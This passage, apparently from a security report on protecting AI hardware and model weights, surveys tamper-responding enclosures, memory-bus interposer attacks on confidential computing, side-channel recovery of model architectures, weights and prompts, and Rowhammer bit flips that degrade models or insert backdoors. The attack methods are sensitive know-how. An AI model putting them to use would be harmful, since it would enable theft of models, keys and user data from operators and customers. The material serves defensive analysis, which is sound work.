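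These figures come from three weeks of research, without a prototype. The study recommends building one and having experts attack it before anyone relies on the design. It also assumes that the owner will cheat only if the chance of being caught is small, because being caught once would mean defeat. But a spy who needs to steal a model only once may not care if the victim finds the damaged filter a week later.

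### How many machines to inspect

Inspections support the other defenses by looking for altered hardware. If a fraction p of the machines is altered and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of machines are altered, checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If 0.1 percent are altered, checking 300 gives a 26 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent requires checking about 3,000.

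The formula assumes that a check never misses an alteration. If inspectors miss half of the alterations in what they examine, 300 checks at an alteration rate of 1 percent have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one, instead of 95 percent. X-rays and complete disassembly miss fewer alterations but cost more. MIRI considers destroying a sample of ten racks, which would cost tens of millions of dollars. A sample that size has a 95 percent chance of including an altered rack only if about a quarter of all racks are altered.

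Sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread cheating, such as a hidden training run that needs thousands of chips, but poor at detecting a single altered machine, which may be enough to leak a key. If one machine in 100,000 has been altered, 300 checks have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it.

### Enclosures that erase their secrets

Banks and other organizations keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, small computers designed to destroy their secrets if someone opens them. A typical design wraps the circuit board in a foil or flexible sheet with fine conductive tracks running back and forth across it, and embeds the package in resin. Drilling through the sheet cuts a track or connects two, which changes the electrical resistance. A small circuit monitors the tracks continuously and runs on a battery, so unplugging the module doesn't disable it.

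The module keeps its master key in memory that needs power to retain data, and stores its other secrets encrypted under that key. When the circuit detects a break, it overwrites the key and cuts the power. Erasing the 32-byte key takes far less than a millisecond and makes the other secrets unreadable, however much data they contain, so the module doesn't need to erase them.

Cold can interfere with erasing a key by cutting power to the memory, because chilled memory may hold its contents for a while afterward. Many modules therefore treat temperatures below −20 °C as an attack. In *Low Temperature Data Remanence in Static RAM* (2002), Skorobogatov tested a range of chips and found that some kept data dangerously long even above that threshold. Overwriting the key, rather than only cutting the power, avoids the problem if the module can finish the overwrite.

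AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) summarizes the four levels of physical security in FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Level 2 requires only that tampering leave visible evidence. At Level 3, the module must immediately erase unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door. Level 4 extends detection to the entire enclosure, so that an intruder can't drill through a side wall undetected. It also requires defenses against deliberate faults and against abnormal voltage or temperature. Utimaco, which makes these modules, recommends Level 4 for places where nobody can guarantee physical security, in *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*.

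### Getting around the mesh

Some published attacks avoided the sensors. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined two models of card terminal then common in British shops. Both had tamper sensors and had passed security evaluations, but the researchers still tapped the line between the card and the terminal, in one case with a bent paper clip. The line carried card details and PINs without encryption, and the sensors didn't cover the route to it.

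An attacker with enough time and equipment can also get past a mesh. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky described months of work on an Infineon security chip with a protective mesh built into the silicon. He used an ion beam to get past the mesh, then read the chip's internal data lines with fine needles.

IBM's 4758 module had the first enclosure to earn the top level of an earlier version of the FIPS standard. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton showed how to extract keys from the module without touching the enclosure, by exploiting a flaw in the software that banks used to give it commands. A sealed enclosure protects keys against drilling but not against commands that the module accepts.

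### Protecting a whole server

A mesh wrapped in resin suits a module the size of a book that produces little heat, but a server needs openings for air, and technicians have to replace its parts. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted about eight times a day, often by faulty hardware. If a technician can switch off the tamper response to make a repair, an attacker can try to use the same procedure.

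*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes an alternative to the mesh. A transmitter and a receiver inside the case measure how radio waves reflect off its contents. A foreign object changes the reflections, so one small device can monitor a large and irregular space. In an idealized enclosure, a prototype detected needles less than a millimeter thick. It also detected simulated probing attacks on a running 19-inch server over ten days.

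Working servers change their own radio reflections, for example when the fans turn, and an attacker might transmit a false signal to hide an intrusion. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a panel whose elements can electronically change how they reflect radio waves. Adjusting the panel made detection more sensitive and robust. If the panel also changed unpredictably, an attacker would have to keep altering the false signal to match.

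### False alarms and irreplaceable data

Sensitive detection is only useful if false alarms are rare. Suppose a server checks its reflections once a second and should have no more than one false alarm in ten years. The chance of a false alarm at each check can then be at most about 3 in a billion. If the readings vary normally and independently, the threshold has to be 5.8 standard deviations from the average, and an intrusion that changes them by less will usually go unnoticed. Ten days of testing can't confirm such a low rate, because even a test with no false alarms would only rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate above about one every three days.

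Real attacks are probably much rarer than false alarms. If a server has one false alarm every ten years and one attack every 10,000 years, there are 1,000 false alarms for each attack. Erasing the secrets at every alarm is then worthwhile only if a theft would do more than 1,000 times as much damage as a needless erasure.

That condition is easy to meet when another copy of the key exists. After a false alarm, the operator has to check the server and reload the key, which may take an hour of work, while a stolen model could be worth billions of dollars. If the erased key was the only way to read the data, a false alarm may be as bad as a theft. A backup key removes that risk but gives attackers a second target, so the backup needs its own module and a recovery procedure that no single employee can carry out.

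Backups don't help as much against an attacker who wants to stop the machines rather than steal from them. Shaking or cooling a rack may trigger the tamper sensors, and each time the keys are erased, work is interrupted. A training run loses everything computed since its last saved checkpoint, plus the time it takes to restart. An operator can reduce the disruption by pausing a server when signs of tampering are weak and erasing its keys only when they are strong. But this gives an intruder more time, and a module certified at Level 3 or above has to erase its unprotected keys as soon as it detects tampering.

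## Memory-bus attacks on confidential computing

A customer who rents a server can't seal it in a tamper-responding enclosure and may not trust the company that owns it. For such customers, chipmakers offer confidential computing, which runs programs in trusted execution environments that even the machine's owner can't access. Intel's SGX, one of the targets of PLATYPUS, protects an enclave, which is part of a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others.

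The hardware stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading the protected data, and encrypts that data on its way to the memory modules. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (Joy, Soh and colleagues, 2024) reports that in AMD's version, a small extra processor called the Secure Processor creates a separate key for each virtual machine. This gives the customer a logical guarantee against any software the machine's owner might run, but the owner also has physical access to the hardware.

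### How a customer checks a remote machine

Customers need some way to tell that a distant machine really has these protections switched on. Attestation provides it, in a sequence that Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes for all the main products:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each processor and issues a certificate for a signing key derived from it.
2. The processor records a fingerprint of the customer's program as it starts.
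3. It signs a report containing the fingerprint and the version of its security firmware.
4. The customer checks the signature, the certificate and the fingerprint, and only then sends any secrets.

Intel's version of attestation uses an extra key. Each machine's Provisioning Certification Key signs a second key, which signs the reports. Anyone who obtains the first key can therefore approve their own signing keys.

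Nvidia's data center GPUs also sign reports about themselves, but a protected virtual machine on the CPU runs the customer's program, checks the GPU's report and controls what the GPU receives. If the CPU's report is false, a genuine GPU report shows only that a genuine GPU exists, not that the customer's program is using it.

### Tapping the memory bus

The memory bus is the set of wires between the processor and its memory modules. An interposer is a small circuit that an attacker places between a module and its socket to record or redirect the traffic. The bus carries clean digital signals, so the attacker doesn't need to interpret faint emissions or make the processor miscalculate.

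Most of what the memory bus carries is ciphertext. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that the encryption circuits are in the memory controllers at the edge of the chip. Data in the processor's caches stays unencrypted, because encrypting every cache access would be too slow, and the design treats everything inside the package as safe.

The addresses on the memory bus are not encrypted. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, used them to work out which parts of memory an enclave was reading. They estimated that a bus-tapping setup cost around $170,000, and for several years people who relied on trusted execution environments could argue that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry out such an attack.

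### The same data gives the same ciphertext

Current server processors encrypt memory with AES in a mode called XTS, 16 bytes at a time. For a block of data P, the ciphertext is:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

E is AES encryption under the memory key, and T is a secret value that the processor calculates from the block's address. The same data gives different ciphertexts at different addresses because T differs. Nothing in the formula changes with time, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes.

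If a program keeps a yes-or-no flag in an otherwise empty block, only two ciphertexts ever appear at that address. An attacker who learns which one means "yes" can read the flag from then on without the encryption key. Blocks with more possible values need a larger dictionary, and a random 128-bit key has far too many possible values to list. The attacker therefore looks for intermediate values with few possibilities, much as power analysis attacks a cipher one key byte at a time.

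In ECDSA, the signing method that EUCLEAK attacked, the device multiplies a fixed public point by a secret random number k. To save time, software prepares a table of small multiples of the point, then works through k a few bits at a time, fetching the matching entry for each group. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k requires 64 fetches. An attacker who knows the ciphertext of each entry can recognize which one is fetched and so learn four bits of k per fetch. As with EUCLEAK, a single signature is then enough to reveal the private key.

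Writing code to resist timing attacks doesn't protect it here, and *Obelix* (2025) calls such code particularly vulnerable. It often writes to two memory locations whether or not it needs to swap their contents, so that both cases take equally long. But an attacker watching the bus can see whether the contents changed, because the ciphertexts change only if the contents do.

### What better memory encryption costs

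The remedy is freshness, which means that the processor mixes a new number into every write so that repeated data no longer produces repeated ciphertext. The first version of SGX did this, but it protected only a small amount of memory. *Obelix* notes that keeping a fresh number for every block doesn't scale to virtual machines with gigabytes of memory. If each 64-byte line needed an 8-byte counter, a terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes of counters. The processor would also have to fetch a counter for each access and check that nobody had replaced it with an old one. When Intel moved SGX to servers, it gave up freshness to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

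An integrity check has less overhead but solves a different problem. Some Intel processors can store a 28-bit authentication code with each line of memory, in space that memory modules normally use for error correction (Intel, 2026). This weakens error correction and makes the memory less reliable. A made-up line would pass the check about once in 268 million attempts. The check confirms that the processor wrote the line, but not that the line is the latest version, so an attacker who records a line together with its code can put both back later. It also does nothing against an attacker who only observes the memory bus.

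Intel rates the confidentiality these protections provide against physical attacks as partial, with or without the integrity check, and lists no protection against replaying old data. It suggests that programmers add random values to sensitive data, but warns that doing this once only enlarges the dictionary. The values have to change at every write, which takes extra storage.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

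Three attacks published in September and October 2025 showed that tapping the bus was much cheaper than people had assumed.

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, records memory traffic on servers with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types now in use. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the interposer cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts. The researchers slowed the memory traffic so that old equipment could record it. They then extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

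Battering RAM redirects memory traffic instead of recording it. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer for less than 50 euros that makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory. One address belongs to the victim and the other to the attacker, who can use it to copy the victim's ciphertext or replace it with an older copy. On SGX, where a single key encrypts the memory of every enclave, the attacker can save an enclave's ciphertext, wait until the same address belongs to their own enclave, then put the ciphertext back and let the processor decrypt it.

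Intel and AMD had already responded to BadRAM, a similar attack from 2024, by checking for such duplicate addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM's interposer evades this check by behaving normally during startup and redirecting memory accesses only later. Its inventors say that the attack leaves no trace, and suggest that maintenance staff or a government agency could get the brief access it needs.

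*TEE.fail* extended the listening attack to DDR5 memory, and therefore to the newest servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer for less than $1,000 with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analyzers. TDX needs at least eight memory modules, which together have 16 channels, but the interposer could observe only one channel. The researchers therefore worked out how the processor spreads addresses across the modules, and changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also kept clearing the processor's caches, because data that stays in a cache never crosses the bus.

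The attacker in this experiment has physical access to the inside of the server and full control of its operating system. A burglar would struggle to get both, but the server's owner, whom confidential computing is supposed to keep out, already has them.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel machine with all its security updates installed. They used it to certify their own signing keys, which let them sign SGX or TDX reports for programs that had no protection at all. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, they recovered signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running in a protected virtual machine. A feature of those servers hides ciphertext from the owner's software but not from someone connected to the memory bus.

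The researchers presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from a GPU. This worked because a forged CPU report concealed the substitution. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running outside any protected area.

### One stolen key, many victims

A customer who verifies an attestation report learns which key signed it, but not where the program is running. An attacker with one stolen key can therefore make any computer look like a protected one. The attacker still has to get customers to connect to that computer, for example by offering a service or by joining a network that accepts any machine with a valid report. Customers who connect find that the signature is valid and send their data, even if they have never used the machine the key was stolen from.

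Some blockchain networks work in the second way, and the damage can spread to all their users. In the Secret network, every participating machine keeps the same master key in an enclave. Chuang and colleagues obtained this key by attacking one machine's enclave, without using the stolen attestation key. If such a network had 1,000 operators, each with a 0.5 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one was dishonest would be over 99 percent.

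The manufacturer can revoke a compromised processor's certificate, but only after someone discovers the compromise. An attack that only reads traffic on the memory bus changes nothing on the machine, so the machine still counts as fully up to date.

Attackers can also get an attestation key without tapping the bus. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob, Krachenfels and Seifert used a voltage glitch to make the permanent startup code of AMD's Secure Processor accept firmware they had signed themselves. They used that firmware to extract the secrets from which the chip's attestation keys are derived. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD's Epyc server processors then on sale. An attacker could buy one of these processors, extract its keys and use them to deceive customers whose virtual machines ran elsewhere.

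By 2026, attackers no longer needed the glitch on the third of those generations, Milan. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to run unauthorized code on the Secure Processor and read out the root secret using software alone. AMD derives a processor's attestation keys from this secret and the firmware version, so an attacker who has the secret can forge a report showing that the latest updates are installed. Locking the server room doesn't stop an administrator from carrying out this attack.

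### A threat model that leaves out the owner's hands

Intel maintains in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for not planning any mitigation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the exclusion as a trade in which manufacturers gave up physical resistance to keep overhead very low, so customers have to trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware.

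Chuang and colleagues reply that many buyers use these products because they don't want to trust the operator. BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, handled millions of dollars a month and relied on TDX to keep its operators honest. The researchers showed that an operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users without being detected.

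AMD had published its exclusion years earlier, and the manufacturers can fairly cite such documents, but other documents gave a different impression. Intel said in an earlier white paper that TDX strengthened defenses against limited forms of physical attack, including active attacks on memory interfaces. The Linux kernel's page on *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* states without qualification that TDX protects virtual machines from "the host and physical attacks", and buyers could reasonably have believed it.

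With physical attacks excluded, confidential computing still promises protection against other customers on the same server, outsiders who break in over the network, and administrators who work only through software, except where there are flaws like the one in AMD's Milan processors. It doesn't promise protection against a server's owner who is willing to spend $1,000 and open the case.

### Better memory and proof of ownership

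Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption circuit, so existing processors will stay vulnerable. For future processors, Peters, Alich and colleagues (2026), in *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels*, propose storing a small random number or counter for each block of memory in part of the error-correction space, so that the processor can read it along with the data instead of making a separate request. They estimate a total slowdown of about 2 percent, including an integrity check. With a 16-bit random number, two writes of the same data would give the same ciphertext only once in 65,536 times. The proposal would leave less space for error correction, and no manufacturer has announced a product based on it.

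Intel's integrity check would make Battering RAM harder, because its interposer can replay data but not the error-correction bits that hold the authentication code. A more elaborate interposer could replay both. The check would not stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because they read memory traffic without altering it.

Putting memory inside the processor's package removes the socket where an interposer goes, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the connections. AI accelerators already keep their main working memory in the package, for speed. But servers need far more memory than currently fits there, so their CPUs still use separate modules. The GPU's on-package memory did not stop TEE.fail from using a borrowed attestation report, because the attack went through the CPU.

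The quickest response has been to check who has the machine. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud provider. The customer compares the machine's identity number in the statement with the one in its attestation evidence. A statement lasts five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. The format has no built-in way to cancel a statement, so it could remain valid after the owner sells the machine.

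Sakurai's TEE Anchor does something similar for Intel, AMD and Arm processors and lets the owner revoke a certificate immediately. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. An older proposal, *Proof of Cloud* (2025), ties the virtual machine to a separate security chip that the cloud provider vouches for, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. All these methods should detect a key stolen from an attacker's own machine, because the manufacturer's certificate links the key to a processor that no trusted provider has claimed.

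Schemes in which a provider endorses its machines' keys fail if a key is stolen from one of those machines. Sakurai explicitly excludes tampering before delivery and attackers who can physically reach the machines. A technician could extract an endorsed key during a repair and use it anywhere until someone notices.

Proof of ownership also brings back some of the trust that confidential computing was meant to make unnecessary. The customer has to trust the provider's guards and technicians, but not all its software and system administrators. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit proprietary software without revealing it, recommends a neutral host with no incentive to cheat either side, and suggests large cloud providers. That can work when two companies distrust each other and both trust a third, but not when the party to be checked owns the data center.

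## What has been extracted from AI chips, and what faults do to models

A GPU that keeps its working memory inside the package has no socket for an interposer, but it still draws current and emits radio waves while it runs a model. An attacker might want the model's architecture (the arrangement and sizes of its layers), its weights (the numbers adjusted in training, often billions of them), its inputs (what users send, such as prompts), or its outputs (what the model returns).

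A model's architecture and weights stay the same from one request to the next, so an attacker can combine millions of recordings to recover them. A prompt or reply may pass through the chip only once, which would leave the attacker with a single recording to work from.

### Architecture from across a room

Architecture is the easiest of the four to recover because it causes large, slow changes in a chip's activity. Each type of layer reads and writes memory in its own pattern, which changes the strength of radio signals the GPU already emits, such as those from its memory clock.

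Xiao, Feng and colleagues exploited this effect with an attack called ModelSpy, which they presented in February 2026 in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*. Their radio receiver and antenna fit in a backpack. They trained a neural network to turn the received signal into a list of layers and settings. Labeled radio recordings are laborious to collect, so they trained the network first on memory-access logs from 2,300 architectures and then on radio recordings from 260 others.

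In tests on another 260 architectures running on five consumer GPUs, normally from 1 meter away, ModelSpy correctly identified 97.6 percent of layer types and 94.0 percent of layer settings. On one of the GPUs, accuracy for layer types was still about 87 percent at 5 meters but fell to 42 percent at 7 meters. A concrete wall lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. The average recording lasted 0.12 seconds.

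ModelSpy was less accurate on unfamiliar hardware, averaging 70.5 percent for layer types when it was trained on one generation of GPU and tested on another. The researchers left large models that run on several GPUs to future work. In a similar attack, researchers at NC State placed a probe directly on a TPU, an AI chip designed by Google, to identify a model's layers. They needed a second device with the same specifications for comparison.

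A stolen architecture can help with other attacks, even though it is not a working model. Xiao and colleagues trained substitute image classifiers with the architectures they had reconstructed, then used them to design slightly altered images meant to fool the originals. The images fooled them 54 percent of the time on average in one set of tests, compared with 31 percent for images designed with a mix of other architectures.

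### Recovering individual weights

Attackers extract weights with the same correlation statistics they use to recover a cipher key. They guess a weight instead of part of the key, then predict how many bits will change when the chip stores the product of that weight and a known input. In 2019 Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek introduced this approach with CSI-NN, an attack on small networks running on a microcontroller. BarraCUDA, published in 2025, recovered weights from a small Nvidia GPU but needed millions of traces.

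BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's general-purpose circuits, whereas *Kraken*, from March 2026, attacked tensor cores, which do most of the matrix arithmetic in modern AI models. It targeted a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer whose GPU chip has no metal cover, so the researchers could hold a probe right above the silicon. The first layer of the test network had 288 weights of 8 bits each.

Each stored result depended on four of these weights, so testing them together would have meant trying 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. The researchers instead chose inputs that were zero for three of the four, leaving only 256 possible values for the remaining weight. The GPU multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs in parallel, and they exploited this by predicting the total number of bits that would change in all 16 results.

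*Kraken* reports recovering all 288 weights, but gives the average number of traces needed as 100,000 in one sentence and 300,000 in another. The chip used each weight at several moments, and combining measurements from three of them reduced the number of traces to about 10,000 for one example weight.

The researchers then tested an RTX 4090, a gaming card, running a language model with about a billion weights. They put an antenna 100 centimeters away, behind glass, which by the usual formula is well into the far field. They recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, 2 million in total. Averaging the repeats improved the signal-to-noise ratio by about 27 dB.

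In this model, each stored result depended on eight weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them, then ranked 5,106 possible values for the eighth. They reported results for three weights, whose correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth. This is strong evidence that the weights leak at that distance, but the researchers call the attack impractical for now and say that metal shielding would stop it.

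### From a few hundred weights to a trillion

A single trace can contain information about many weights, so the number of traces doesn't have to grow in proportion to the size of the model. The analysis does, because the attacker has to search for each weight separately. If the attacker doesn't know the seven neighboring weights, the stored result is:

s = w₈x₈ + R

R is the combined contribution of the other seven weights. If the attacker can keep R constant while changing x₈, R is a single unknown 32-bit number. The attacker then has to test up to 2³² values of R with each of the 5,106 values of w₈, or about 2⁴⁴ (1.8 × 10¹³) combinations per weight.

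The table applies this to a model with a trillion weights and to a fine-tuning adapter with 10 million. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains to specialize an existing model. If the existing model is public, the attacker needs only the adapter. The times are based on 10,000 operations per guess, a few for each of the 4,000 averaged traces, and 10¹⁵ operations per second on each chip.

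| Target | Weights | Guesses | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 10¹² | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 5,600 years |
| Adapter | 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 20 days |

An attack on an adapter might therefore take a manageable amount of effort, but an attacker can't simply choose the inputs it requires. A language model converts each word or word fragment, called a token, into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker can't change one number independently of the others. *Kraken* suggests forcing values with a laser or attacking the individual multiplications inside the tensor cores, but it demonstrates neither method and does not extract an adapter.

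Defenders also can't rely on a whole model taking 5,600 years to recover. If an attacker could measure each multiplication separately, R would no longer matter and each weight would take only 5,106 guesses. A single chip could then work through a trillion weights in about 14 hours. Getting clear enough measurements would be harder. The radio in the far-field experiment took 4 million samples per second. If a model with a billion weights took 50 milliseconds to process an input, each sample would cover about 5,000 weights, and each weight would add noise to the measurement of the others.

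Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies weight recovery at Binghamton University, argued in April 2026 on the blog Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can recover billions of weights reliably. Rakin suggests that attackers could instead use side channels to learn general features of the weights, such as how many are zero or how many bits each one has, and then train a copy to match the original model's behavior.

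However, an attacker may not need billions of weights. Some want only an adapter or a confidential prompt, and a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the model needs only its 32-byte key. The argument is strongest for keys, which researchers have extracted from many kinds of device. For adapters, it still rests only on calculation.

### Prompts and replies

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, tried to recover the text a model was processing. They ran a language model with about a billion weights on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and held a probe against the underside of the board. To choose each token, the model multiplies its hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, by a table of weights, which gives a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. This multiplication took about 22.5 milliseconds, long enough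 to record in detail.

The researchers converted the recordings into images showing the strength of each frequency over time and trained an image-recognition network on them. The network could distinguish 50 words related to health and privacy with 97.2 percent accuracy from one recording each. Training used about 1,700 recordings per word, though 250 per word were enough for 89 percent accuracy.

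Another version of the attack estimated the hidden state itself, then used the model's public weights to score the whole vocabulary. For words it had seen in training, it ranked the correct token first 94.3 percent of the time. For 25 words it had not seen, the correct token was never among the top five, but its median rank was 54. Identifying one token out of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, and one out of 54 takes fewer than 6, so a typical recording of an unseen word supplied about 11 of the 17 bits. The replies in this experiment were only two words long, but in a longer text an attacker might use the surrounding words to choose among the remaining candidates.

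The hidden state also depends on the prompt, so the researchers trained another network to reconstruct prompts from it. The reconstructed prompt contained the right keyword in 88.7 percent of 1,024 tests. This is weak evidence about ordinary prompts, because every test prompt told the model to say "hello" and the keyword, so recovering the reply already revealed most of the prompt.

Alhalawani and colleagues also fixed the processor's clock speed and used an electrical signal to mark when the multiplication began. They believe an attacker could manage without either, but they did not test this. They also did not try the attack on a GPU.

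### Many requests at once

A data center GPU usually processes many users' requests together in a batch. Batching hides prompts better than it hides weights. The chip multiplies each weight by data from every request, so an attacker who knows all the inputs can use all the results, much as *Kraken* did with its 16 parallel multiplications. For an attacker trying to read one user's prompt, the other requests are noise. If 64 unrelated requests leak equally at the same instant, the signal-to-noise ratio for one of them can't exceed 1/63. The attacker can't average the noise away if the prompt appears only once.

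The far-field tests don't show how much protection this gives, because the researchers filled their batches of 32 and 128 with copies of the same input.

These experiments targeted a Raspberry Pi, a small Nvidia computer, a TPU and consumer graphics cards. None targeted a data center rack, where dozens of accelerators work side by side, often on parts of the same model. Getting a near-field probe close to a powerful GPU also means removing its heatsink, which may make the GPU overheat and shut down.

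### What one flipped bit does to a model

Changing a model's weights can take far less precision than reading them. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f:

value = ±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

A weight of 0.01 has an exponent of 8, or 01000 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits changes the exponent to 24, which multiplies the weight by 65,536, to about 655. That one weight can overwhelm all the others that contribute to the same result. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead changes the weight by less than 0.1 percent.

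Weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers are less fragile, because flipping one bit changes a weight by at most half of the available range. But in 2019 Rakin, He and Fan published a method for choosing bits that do serious damage when flipped. They reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point.

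An attacker can also insert a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger. Li, Meng and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single bit flip can be enough to insert one.

The matrix checks described earlier don't detect altered weights. But weights don't change while a model is in use, so an operator can regularly compare a hash of the weights in memory with the original hash.

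### Rowhammer on GPUs

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a discrete graphics card. GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond as ordinary computer memory, so a single thread can't read a row often enough to disturb the neighboring rows. The attack used many threads in parallel and came close to the maximum of 500,000 reads in each 22-millisecond refresh period.

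GPUHammer induced bit flips in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also offer. It produced only eight flips in the four memory banks tested, but flipping the first exponent bit of one weight in each of five image classifiers was enough to reduce their accuracy by 56 to 80 percent. The attacker has to run programs on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's weights placed in vulnerable cells, and error correction has to be off.

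*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused far more bit flips. Memory chips have a defense against Rowhammer that is meant to detect rows a program reads unusually often and refresh their neighbors. Attackers overload this defense by also reading many decoy rows. Earlier GPU attacks spent as much time on each decoy as on each row meant to cause flips, while *GPUThor* read the rows meant to cause flips up to 6.6 times as often as *GPUHammer* had. GPUs merge repeated requests from the same group of threads, so the attack also had to spread its requests across different groups.

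The table shows the results with error correction off. The last two columns count cases in the four banks tested on each card in which two or three flips fell within the same 16 bytes.

| GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The earlier attack had caused about 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000.

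### What error-correcting memory stops

When error correction is on, these cards appear to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. The code corrects any single flip and detects any two, but three flips can look like one, which makes the code "correct" the wrong bit. Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defense against Rowhammer, though error correction uses 6.25 percent of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent. The cloud provider that Lin and colleagues used for three of their four cards didn't let customers turn it on.

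Error correction works well when flips are rare. A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks of 16 bytes. If n flips land at random in B blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about:

n²/(2B)

At 16 flips per gigabyte, chance would produce about two double flips per million gigabytes. At the A5000's rate of 377,552 flips per gigabyte, it would produce about 1,060 per gigabyte. The researchers tested a quarter of a gigabyte, where chance would produce about 265 double flips, and found 306, so chance alone explains most of them. The expected number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so ten times as many flips produce about 100 times as many errors that the code can't correct.

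Lin and colleagues then attacked an A6000 with error correction on. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it miscorrected without reporting it. A detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset. They could cause about one detected error an hour, and they estimate that a cloud server that takes 18 minutes to recover would lose over a fifth of its working time.

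The attack could also give an ordinary user administrator control of the host computer. The card lets programs run for about another 10 milliseconds after it detects an error. Lin and colleagues flipped bits in the table that controls which memory a program can access, then used that time to change the host's memory. This worked only if the host had switched off the hardware that restricts the GPU's access to host memory. The attack using the miscorrected error worked even with that protection on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, but the final attack took less than two minutes. An administrator can usually copy a model's weights directly instead of inferring them from measurements.

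These results don't necessarily apply to AI data centers. The same attack caused no bit flips on several newer Nvidia cards or on the A30, a server GPU that uses high-bandwidth memory, as the largest AI accelerators do. High-bandwidth memory can be vulnerable, since separate tests of an earlier generation found flips after about 20,000 reads of a row. Newer versions also correct errors inside the memory chips, but this correction can still fail if several bits flip together.

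Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error-correcting codes and memory that counts how often each row is read. Until such hardware is available, operators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, because an attacker usually causes many single-bit flips before finding a useful double or triple flip. On the cards Lin and colleagues tested, however, the counter for corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand errors.

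## Whether any logical guarantee survives physical access

The attacks described so far suggest a general argument that logical guarantees mean nothing once somebody can reach the hardware. It has four premises:

1. Engineers prove every logical guarantee relative to a model of the machine.
2. Every real machine departs from its model under some measurement or disturbance that an attacker can achieve.
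3. A determined challenger (a state, or perhaps a rival AI) can get close enough to carry it out.
4. The defender can't detect the attack and respond in time.

If all four hold, the skeptic is mostly right that no logical guarantee survives on a single machine that holds its secrets in plain form. As a general claim, the conclusion is too broad, because some guarantees don't depend on the attacked machine.

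### How far each premise holds

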